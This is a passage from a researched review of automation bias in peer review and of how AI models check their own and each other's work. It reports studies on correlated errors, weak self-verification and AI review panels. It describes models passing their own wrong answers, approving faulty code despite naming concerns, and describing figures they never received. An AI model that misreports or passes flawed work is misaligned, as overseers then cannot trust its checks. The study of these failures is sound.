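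Explanations from the AI mostly failed to help. When radiologists saw heatmaps of the image areas behind an AI's suggestion, their accuracy improved only if the suggestion was right, and they tended to over-diagnose if it was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), however, had people solve mazes and found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make a hard answer easier to check. Making answers easier to check seems a reasonable standard for review tools. If a tool reports that "the sample sizes in the abstract and the results section differ" and gives both page numbers, a referee can check the claim without having to trust the tool.

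Romeo and Conti's review probably overstates how common automation bias is. They searched for papers that mentioned automation bias, over-reliance or cognitive bias, and researchers who found that people used AI sensibly may not have used those terms. Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Their participants followed AI advice that fitted their existing beliefs and resisted advice that didn't. In one, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), people deciding whether to end teachers' contracts were more likely to act on low algorithmic scores when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. A referee with this tendency would adopt a model's harsh critique of a paper they disliked but ignore the same critique of a paper they admired. Using the model would then make the referee's report look better supported without providing a check on their judgment.

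Less checking doesn't always mean worse decisions. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) gave people an AI dashboard for choosing between job candidates. Those who saw one overall score checked the details less than those who saw separate scores, but they decided equally well. Across the whole experiment, though, people who examined the AI's recommendations more closely tended to make better decisions.

### When people trust a tool too little

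Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the habit of rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than a person's. This habit also leads to missed defects when a reviewer dismisses a correct flag.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight. Seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average, but seeing contextual information that the AI did not have did. The radiologists also treated the predictions and their own information as statistically independent, which is the same mistake as multiplying two miss rates when both checks have trouble with the same cases. A person who underweights a tool's predictions and also treats them as independent can trust the tool too little when it disagrees with them and be too reassured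 when it agrees.

People are most likely to distrust a tool after watching it fail. Beck and colleagues cite Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), who found that people turned against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms did better than humans overall. Trust also depends on how much people know about AI. In an aircraft-identification experiment with about 9,000 participants, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that people who knew very little about AI tended to avoid it, those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and only those who knew a lot came close to the right balance. If referees behave the same way, a short introductory course on AI could move some of them from distrust to over-reliance.

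People also seem more willing to accept a machine's calculations than its answers to social or ethical questions, and Macnamara notes that clear, objective criteria reduce aversion to machine advice. This suggests that reviewers would accept a tool's arithmetic and resist its assessment of a paper's importance, but the evidence is mixed. In the grading experiment, humanities teachers deferred to the AI slightly more than science and mathematics teachers did.

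People's stated opinions of a tool don't reliably predict whether they will follow it. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, summarised by Romeo and Conti, radiologists rated diagnostic advice as worse when it supposedly came from an AI, but still relied on it. An editor who asks referees whether they trust their tools will therefore learn little about how carefully they check the tools' output.

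When reviewers use a tool to find errors, distrusting it has a more limited downside than relying on it too much. A reviewer who ignores the tool loses only its help and some time, but one who over-relies on it can catch fewer errors than they would have caught alone. This doesn't make distrust the better policy, because unaided reviewers miss so many errors that they may lose a lot by ignoring the tool.

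### When the submission itself seems to have been checked

Reviewers might also check less carefully because a submission reads well, or because they assume the submitter's tool has already caught the obvious mistakes. These effects could be the biggest difference between review where both sides use AI and review where only one side does. None of the experiments above tested them. In each experiment, the person doing the checking received the automated advice, and the researchers didn't vary how polished the underlying material was or whether it came with a claim that a machine had checked it.

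The closest evidence on whether people check less when they assume something else has checked comes from a questionnaire in Skitka's first experiment. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). The analysis included only 39 students, and they answered after the flights, so they may have been rationalizing their mistakes. Skitka also cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone, apparently because each expected the others to be watching. If people treat a machine as another watcher, a referee who assumes that the author's model has checked the references is in a similar position.

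Survey researchers face a similar problem when one clerk sorts people's written answers into categories and another verifies the result. Beck and colleagues took their hypotheses from a framework for this kind of work by Lyberg and colleagues (2012), which holds that people who can see an earlier decision tend to accept it. Accepting it saves effort, they may think well of whoever made it, and they expect it to follow some logic. These reasons apply to a finished manuscript as much as to a tool's suggestion. Reviewers may also extend trust from their own tool to the submitter's. Romeo and Conti, citing Duan and colleagues (2024), report that people carry trust over from one AI system to another but rarely assume that one person is reliable because another was.

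There is even less evidence on whether good writing makes reviewers check less. Romeo and Conti mention that people find longer AI explanations more plausible, but those are explanations of recommendations, not journal articles. It is plausible that careless prose used to be a rough sign of careless work and stops being one when a model can polish any draft. A referee who still relaxes when the writing is clean would then miss more defects than before. But clear prose also leaves more attention for the substance, and some referees read more suspiciously when they think a model wrote the text. The experiments above don't show which of these effects is larger.

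Studies of students, doctors, teachers and online workers have found that people with a fallible aid miss some of what it misses and follow some of its bad advice. The tasks mostly took seconds or minutes and had a single right answer, so the size of the effect in a review that takes days is an extrapolation. Macnamara regards AI-induced bias and complacency as still untested even for researchers who check data that a model has extracted from studies, and suggests randomly assigning skilled researchers to work without a model or to use one as an assistant, an independent second coder or a judge.

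An experiment that tested the submitter's AI check and the reviewer's AI tool together would need one more random assignment. Some reviewers would learn that the submitter had checked the document with AI and others would not, and half of each group would have an AI review tool. All of them would read the same documents with the same planted defects. If the notice and the tool each made reviewers miss ten more defects in a hundred, reviewers with both might miss twenty more. They might also miss little more than ten, if either one alone is enough to make a reviewer stop opening the source documents.

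## When one AI model checks another's work

If reviewers read less closely after a tool has checked a document, the errors the tool misses matter more. The tool can pass an error in a model-written document because it approves most things or because it would have made the same mistake. Stricter instructions can make a lenient checker object more often, but also cause more false alarms. They do little when the checker has reached the same wrong answer as the writer, because it finds nothing to object to.

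### Why a checker may repeat the writer's mistake

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so a false claim that many websites repeat can end up in all of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. It lists overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes. But forecasts are a poor test of shared flaws, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

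If the same model writes and checks a piece of work, both steps use the same weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. A fresh session removes the earlier conversation but not the gaps in the model's knowledge. *QED* (2026), for example, describes a system for writing mathematical proofs. Its developers first had one model write and check proofs in separate calls, and the checker often missed subtle flaws.

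A checker can also repeat the author's mistake when it has to redo the author's reasoning. Some answers are easier to check. For example, anyone can check a solution to an equation by substituting it into the equation, without solving the equation again.

An AI reviewer that is generally ready to approve work may pass it even after noticing a problem. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), AI code reviewers often passed faulty software changes. In 163 cases the reviewer named a specific functional concern but still passed the change, and in 106 it raised no concern. A stricter rule for turning concerns into rejections might have stopped some of the 163, but not the 106.

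### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of over 350 models. Their largest datasets came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other, Helm, with 71. When two models were both wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

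Suppose a checker answers each question itself and accepts only answers that match its own. With the Helm figure, it would accept the writer's error on 60% of the questions that both get wrong. It would reject the writer's answers to the other 40%, but its own answers to those would also be wrong.

Comparing models' shared errors with random choice overstates how similar the models are, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that raw agreement has to be interpreted in light of how attractive each wrong option is. Models with nothing in common might still choose the same wrong answer. Whatever explains the overlap, a tempting error still gets past both checks.

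Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed on more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, this agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, and more than 5 points higher for one standard deviation more accuracy in either model. Two accurate models make fewer errors, but have a larger share of them in common.

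*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found something similar among models that judge which of two responses is better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Gemini. The correlation between leading models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, was only 0.07, but the open-weight models were less accurate judges. A reviewer who replaces one company's best model with another's may therefore gain little independence.

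Polling many models has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly on a test of Colombian law, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but wrong answers sometimes won the vote.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether this similarity affects how models judge each other. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so raw agreement says little about similarity. They measured how far agreement exceeds that chance level:

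similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In their version, two different wrong answers count as disagreement, and the calculation uses the probabilities that models assign to each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjustment for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the same questions, by 51% to 41%. Across 130 models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. These findings are correlations, and proving that similarity causes the lenient scores would require making a model less similar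 without changing its ability, which nobody knows how to do well.

### Why choosing another model family may not be enough

If similar models share errors, the obvious remedy is a checker from another family, or separately developed line of models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 open-weight models from five families. They measured false agreement, where two models accept the same false claim. They used the models' written verdicts and also probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

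With one type of probe, pairs of models from different families had an error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet their rates of false agreement were close, at 8.9% across families and 9.8% within them. With another type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

This follows from the joint-miss formula, in which a lower correlation shrinks only the covariance term and leaves the product of the two models' error rates unchanged. Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the checker from the other family accepts 26% of false claims instead of 20%, false agreement returns to 9.8%. A reviewer who picks a less accurate checker for the sake of variety can easily lose the benefit. In the experiment, false agreement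 ranged from 0.5% to 29% between pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues presented models with opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written verdicts were false, and contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. The test misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

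### Models that judge their own wrong answers

In that experiment, both models judged ready-made claims rather than each other's writing. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how models check their own and other models' answers. Six models answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each then judged, in a fresh session, whether its own answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Their verdicts on right and wrong answers together were mistaken 48.5% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would be.

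Checkers that are lenient toward all answers could produce that result without being more lenient toward their own. To separate these two explanations, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without revealing which model had written them. The models made 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers. From these, the researchers statistically estimated how lenient each checker was in general, how easily each writer's errors passed, and how much the odds of acceptance rose when a model judged its own answer.

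Own-error acceptance is a model's tendency to pass its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. For all six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the answer was the model's own, by a factor of 2.32 to 8.53. A checker that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% of its own at the low end of that range and about 90% at the high end.

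Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output whether or not it is right, may explain part of this. In a further test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, models preferred their own answers by 7.1 percentage points more when the answers were wrong. The gap varied widely between models. It was 26 points for Gemma-4 and close to zero for MedGemma, the model that most readily accepted its own errors, while Phi-4's estimate went the other way. There is strong evidence that these models pass their own errors too readily. It is less clear that they favour their errors more than their correct answers, but a reviewer's tool lets errors through in either case.

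Other researchers have found self-preference in models that rank answers. A model may rank its own answers first because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares models' scores with reference judgments of quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares a model's ranking of its own medical answer with other models' rankings of the same answer. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, and hiding the writers' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that more capable models tended to favour their own wrong answers over better ones, and that superficial features of the wording influenced this preference. Those features would remain after names were removed from a submission.

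Jin and colleagues also tried hiding the original answer and having the checker solve the problem afresh, which should help if seeing a plausible answer is what misleads it. In 79.0% of cases where the original answer was wrong, the new one matched the error or was compatible with it. By a stricter count, only about 8% of the new answers were right. Accepting an answer whenever a fresh attempt agreed with it let through 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, which was worse than asking the model for a verdict.

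### Replacing the verdict with a narrower question

The repair that Jin and colleagues propose, MirageCheck, makes the model look for a specific piece of evidence. It applies only to answers that the model has already accepted, and uses the same model in fresh sessions:

1. The model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer. It then writes a neutral question about what the image would have to show to distinguish the two answers. It cannot see the image while writing this question.
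2. A fresh session receives the image and the neutral question, but neither answer, and records what it sees.
3. Another session receives that record and the two answers in random order, and picks the one that the record supports. The original acceptance stands only if this is the first answer.

Jin and colleagues report that MirageCheck accepted wrong answers at a rate 14.6 percentage points lower than the best existing alternative, in which the model notes its findings before it sees the answer. Their averages by dataset show a larger drop, from 58.9% to 39.5%. Balanced accuracy, which weights right and wrong answers equally and would be 50% for guessing, rose from 57.8% to 61.2% in those averages.

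On one dataset, MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy from 56% to 64%, while randomly rejecting the same number of answers reduced it, so the gain did not come just from rejecting more answers. But MirageCheck wrongly rejected 31% of correct answers there, up from 15%, and it needed about nine model calls per answer.

The quality of checking also matters when submitters let a model revise its own drafts. When the models used ordinary verdicts as feedback for five rounds, their average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck it stayed at 41.3%, so better checking prevented the decline but barely improved the answers.

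All six models were small, open and far less capable than the strongest current ones, and medical images seem to be unusually hard to check. In a sample comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones. The rates therefore shouldn't be applied to a leading model that reads a manuscript. The method might still work for manuscripts, though Jin and colleagues did not test it on documents. For example, a reviewer could ask the tool whether the same patients appear in both groups and compare its answer with the authors' claim, instead of asking whether the analysis is sound.

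### When a second model helps

The evidence for using a different model is more encouraging. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured a checker's usefulness as the share of correct answers among those it accepts, minus the share of correct answers overall. If a writer is right 60% of the time and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

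Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from another model family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the writer's. Gorbett and colleagues found that changing families made little difference, but they used a different task. Their models judged the same bare claims and could not influence each other, whereas a checker that reads a solution can be swayed by reasoning that resembles its own. Lu and colleagues' result is therefore closer to document review, although the solutions were mostly short. They also found larger gains in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

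Strong models gained especially little from checking their own work, perhaps because they already check while they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1–2% for two older model families. A submitter's model may therefore have removed its easiest errors before anyone asks it for a review. Strong models' errors may also be harder for any checker to find, even one that doesn't make the same errors. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that the writing model's ability determines how detectable its errors are.

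Using a different model as the reviewer can also make results worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models in every combination of writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final program.

| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
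| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably, so self-review can help. But when it reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 13 working ones and fixed only three faulty ones. Claude was the better programmer, and its reviews of GPT-5.5's drafts helped most, so the reviewer's ability seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it was a different model from the author. The reviewer could break programs because it was able to rewrite them, whereas a referee's tool that only lists objections would have raised false alarms instead.

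The study closest to document review is *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which used 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. A model, Claude Opus 4.6 according to Song's logs, wrote them and planted 150 defects in them. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions together found 64 of the defects, or 42.7%. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 together found 85, or 56.7%.

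GPT-5.4, the second model, found 29 defects that the same-model review missed, and the same-model review found 21 that GPT-5.4 missed. Both reviews missed the same 65 defects, more than the roughly 54 expected if their misses had been independent.

It is unclear whether the mixed pair did better because GPT-5.4 was a different model or because it was a better reviewer. One GPT-5.4 review found 64 defects, as many as two same-model reviews combined. On the 29 items where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 defects and the mixed pair found 82, a difference too small to rule out chance. A weaker model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than same-model review. Because one model wrote everything, the experiment can't show whether Claude would have been equally useful as a second reviewer of GPT-5.4's writing.

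The kind of document also seemed to matter. On the tutorials, each of the six arrangements with a different model scored higher than any of the four with the same model. On code, the same model in a new session did best. Song did not test these differences for significance.

The records are a more serious problem. Song excluded 14 failed calls, and also excluded one set of self-reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The remaining same-model reviews, including those behind the 42.7%, have no raw model output to check them against. The scoring may also favour GPT-5.4. A program matched findings to the planted defects partly by comparing their words with Korean descriptions, but 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the first run were in English. The same model may therefore have found some of the defects it was scored as missing, but described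 them in English.

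## What AI tools find and miss in research papers

Research papers are harder for review tools to check than short answers or programs because they can run to dozens of pages and their defects range from a wrong digit to a missing control group. In 2026 several teams compared AI reviews of papers with human ones, or measured how many known defects AI reviewers found. The share found ranged from 99% to almost none, depending largely on which models the researchers used and what they asked the models to do.

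### AI reviews compared with paid experts

The strongest result in favour of AI reviewers comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), which compared them with human reviewers who had good reasons to do the job well. The study used 124 drafts and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts from other institutions to comment on papers before journal submission. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

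Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every draft under two conditions. In one, it received the anonymised manuscript and the human reviewers' guidelines, but no tools. In the other, it had instructions written for an AI reviewer and could search the web. GPT-5.5, from another company, listed the topics that mattered for each paper, such as its figures and tables, and then compared the AI and human reviews on those topics. Former journal editors also judged a sample of the paired reviews blind. The AI reviews were better than the human ones on every criterion by wide margins. They cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

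An AI judge may score a review higher just because it reads like AI prose. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and they also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The editors' verdicts are better evidence on this point. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the editors also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases.

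None of these measures counts the defects a review found. The drafts were real work in progress with no planted defects, so nobody knew how many there were to find. The rate of incorrect claims shows how often a reviewer misreads the paper or raises a false alarm, but a review can be right in everything it mentions and still miss a fatal flaw. RapidPeer reviews are also meant to help authors revise, not to decide whether a journal should publish, and King and Worthington did not measure whether the papers improved. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) thinks AI reviews can help improve papers, but that the decision to publish still needs an accountable editor with trusted human reviewers.

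Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which the human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. They also cite a study of 40 cardiology manuscripts in which two editors rated AI reviews higher than human ones on five of seven criteria. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature-family journals point by point. According to CMU, which offers its own review tool, GPT-5.2 did at least as well as the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Opus 4.8 result, since GPT-5.2 is an older model.

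### Tests with known defects

Of the tests with known defects, the one most favourable to AI tools used reports of clinical trials. Ruslan Rust and colleagues gave 15 models a set of manuscripts that 607 human reviewers had already reviewed, and a second set of trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of methodological error. The newer papers reduced the risk that a model had memorised the answers. A Russian news report, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), gives average detection rates of 53% to 99% for the models and about 27% for human reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 94%. Anthropic made both the top scorer and the two models that marked the reviews, but the marking models had to follow a fixed answer key.

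*Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) found much lower detection rates. The study planted one methodological or statistical flaw, suited to the field, in each of 200 articles published in 2026 by journals including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The best of four models found 60.5% of the flaws and the worst found 17.0%.

The models also reviewed the 200 articles without the planted flaws, and 75.6% of those reviews recommended major revision or rejection. Hamroun takes this as a sign that the models find fault with sound work, though some of the criticisms may have been justified, since human reviewers miss many defects. Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, a newsletter on AI in science, mentions an audit that found substantive coding errors in 26 of 110 published economics and political science articles. But the share of reviews recommending major revision or rejection ranged from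 17.5% for one of Hamroun's models to 100% for another, and an editor learns nothing from a recommendation of major revision if the model makes it for every paper.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026) reported even lower rates. The audit tested two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 55 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that contained 145 planted errors. Each error contradicted evidence elsewhere in the paper, so a careful reader could catch it. For example, an abstract might claim that a method was 2.5 times faster when the results showed 2.25 times. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when instructed to cross-check numbers, claims and figures.

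Under the ordinary prompt, neither model detected any case where the text reversed the direction of a trend. The models found fewer errors when given the figures than when given only the text. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the models had never received.

The audit also compared the models' scores with human referees' scores on a larger sample of 165 papers. Human referees gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clear acceptances 6.8. Working from the text alone, the models gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2, so their scores would have told an editor almost nothing about which papers were good.

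Both models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so their detection rates are a poor guide to what a reviewer could achieve with a current tool. Pixtral also proposed the planted errors and graded the reviews, including its own. Alharbi regraded 63 of those judgments by hand and agreed with 92.1% of them.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A reader can spot a wrong number because it conflicts with another number in the paper, but to notice that a sentence about how many participants dropped out is missing, the reader has to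 know that this kind of paper should include one.

### Why the detection rates differ so much

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* separates the effect of the model from the effect of its instructions. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. Each test copy contained only four errors, one each in the citations, the numbers, the mathematics and the general content. Three leading models reviewed the papers twice, once after a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with 978 lines of instructions on what to check. On the astrophysics papers they found these shares of the errors:

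| Model | One-sentence request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

The best model found five times as many errors as the worst when given the short request. Detailed instructions tripled Gemini's detection rate but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. When a model omits an error from an ordinary report, it may not have detected the error, or it may have left it out as too minor. Better instructions help in the second case, and they can also direct the model to passages it would otherwise have checked less closely.

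*Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) also reports that a model detects a high proportion of planted contradictions when it works through the manuscript in detail before writing the review. Clanuwat attributes this to both the model and the method.

Claude Opus 4.7 is closely related to the model whose reviews beat those of paid experts, yet with the short request it found little more than a third of the planted errors. The versions and settings differ, and Zubeldia and colleagues did not test human reviewers on the same papers, but the two results are compatible. If human reviewers find only about a quarter of the methodological errors in a paper, as in the clinical-trial test, a review can be much better than theirs and still miss most of the errors.

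Retrieval and code execution helped where the model could not settle a question by reading. Zubeldia and colleagues built SKEPTHICAL, a system that retrieves the cited papers and checks them against the manuscript's claims about them. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, perhaps because the models already knew that literature. In that field, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81.1% of all errors and SKEPTHICAL found 76.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7's detection of numerical errors rose from 79.1% to 91.1% when it could run code, with the same detailed instructions.

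Two small open models trained for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field. One was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews and seems to have learned to write like a referee but not to find mistakes. The other was a detector from *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026), which reports that small models can learn to detect errors effectively from its data. A detector may do well on the kinds of error in its training set but badly on those in another team's set. Similarly, a review tool that a journal buys because it did well on the supplier's own test could do worse on the journal's submissions.

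Most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and flags on mathematics were the main source of false alarms. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the best system, which caught 71 errors, may also have flagged many that did not exist.

A model's verdict on a paper can also change when the paper's defects have not. Torres summarises an experiment on 200 published papers in which four models were given one added sentence saying that the manuscript had already been revised once. Their overall acceptance rate rose from 4% to 18%, and that of Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 15.5% to 68.5%. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) gave the same 150 papers to six AI reviewers. One rated 7% of them weak accept or better, and another rated 99% that high. An editor who wants to know what is wrong with a paper should therefore look at the specific objections and largely ignore the recommendation.

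### Panels of AI reviewers

Litvak's pooled result suggests that a journal could catch most errors by using several models, but the results in Mueller's *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026) are less encouraging. Mueller tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as other humans did. But a panel of eight scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans.

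A standard formula shows how correlation can shrink a panel. If n reviewers are equally accurate and each pair of them has error correlation ρ, their average score is as reliable as that of this many independent reviewers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Eight reviewers are equivalent to 2.4 independent reviewers if the correlation between their errors is 0.33, and to 3.0 if it is 0.24. Adding more reviewers would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about three in the first case and four in the second. This simplifies Mueller's comparison, since human reviewers' errors are somewhat correlated too.

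Mueller also compared the written reviews, which matters because correlated scores do not prove that the models overlook the same defects. Together, the eight models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Eight independent reviewers who each missed 70% would together miss only about 6%. For them to miss 33% to 47% together, each would have to miss 87% to 91%. So either the individual models were very poor at finding the weaknesses that humans find, or they tended to miss the same ones.

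Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) points out that the study measures agreement with recorded human judgments, not scientific truth. The human reviews are an imperfect answer key because referees can raise weaknesses that aren't real, and the models may find real defects that no human mentioned.

Another human reviewer might also have missed many of those points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* compared 19,901 pairs of points from different human reviewers and found that only about 0.5% made the same criticism of the same thing on the same evidence. That is a strict definition of agreement, but the result shows that missing a referee's point is not in itself a sign of poor reviewing.

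Some of the gap reflects differences in emphasis. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared reviews by three models with human reviews of 300 ICLR papers. Complaints about too few comparisons with other methods were more common in the models' reviews, while complaints about computing costs were more common in the human reviews. A journal that replaced its human referees with several models would probably get plenty of comments about missing comparisons and too few about computing costs.

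Letting the AI models read each other's reviews did not help either. Conference reviewers normally read each other's reports and the authors' reply before an area chair, a senior reviewer, recommends a decision. When the AI reviewers went through these stages, they kept their shared errors. Newsroom America reports that their ratings became closer to each other after they read the other reviews, but no closer to the human ratings. An editor who saw eight models converge on a score could easily take the agreement as confirmation that the score was right.

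Mueller tried six remedies, including a more varied set of models, prompts that pointed out missed weaknesses, and instructions not to conform. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. Mueller concludes that AI reviews are useful for raising concerns, but that a panel of models should not score papers without a human involved.

The difference from Litvak's 93% is probably due to what the panels had to find. An inserted error has a definite location, and the panel catches it if just one model reports it correctly. Referees also question a paper's novelty or whether an experiment supports a general claim. Models trained on similar material may share a view of what is acceptable, so they may all miss the same weakness.

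Pooling AI reviewers also gives the referee more to read. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a study of 20 computer architecture submissions, raising the number of AI reviewers from four to ten increased the comments per paper from 38 to 94 and the false alarms from 9 to 29. More than a third of the additional comments were false alarms. A referee with an afternoon for the whole review can't examine 94 comments properly and might dismiss the few that matter.

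Models do even worse at judging which research is worth doing. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published TASTE, a test in which models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, newer models scored around chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

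### Fewer errors found in new mathematics papers

In the tests with planted defects, researchers inserted the errors into finished papers, so authors had no chance to remove them with AI first. Mathematics offers an early look at what happens when many authors may have started using AI to correct their papers.

*AI reviews are the new normal* (Gehrunger, 2026) describes a study for MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from arXiv preprints and searched for explicit counterexamples, cases where a theorem is false as stated. The researchers then had each counterexample verified and classified by severity.

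| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Loose wording, but clear intent | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The percentages for major errors represent 39 papers with such errors in the earlier group and two in the later one. At the earlier rate, about eight of the later papers would have had a major error. The drop is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although two more cases would have doubled the later figure. The evidence for a fall in minor errors is stronger, because 22 of the later papers had them, compared with about 42 expected at the earlier rate.

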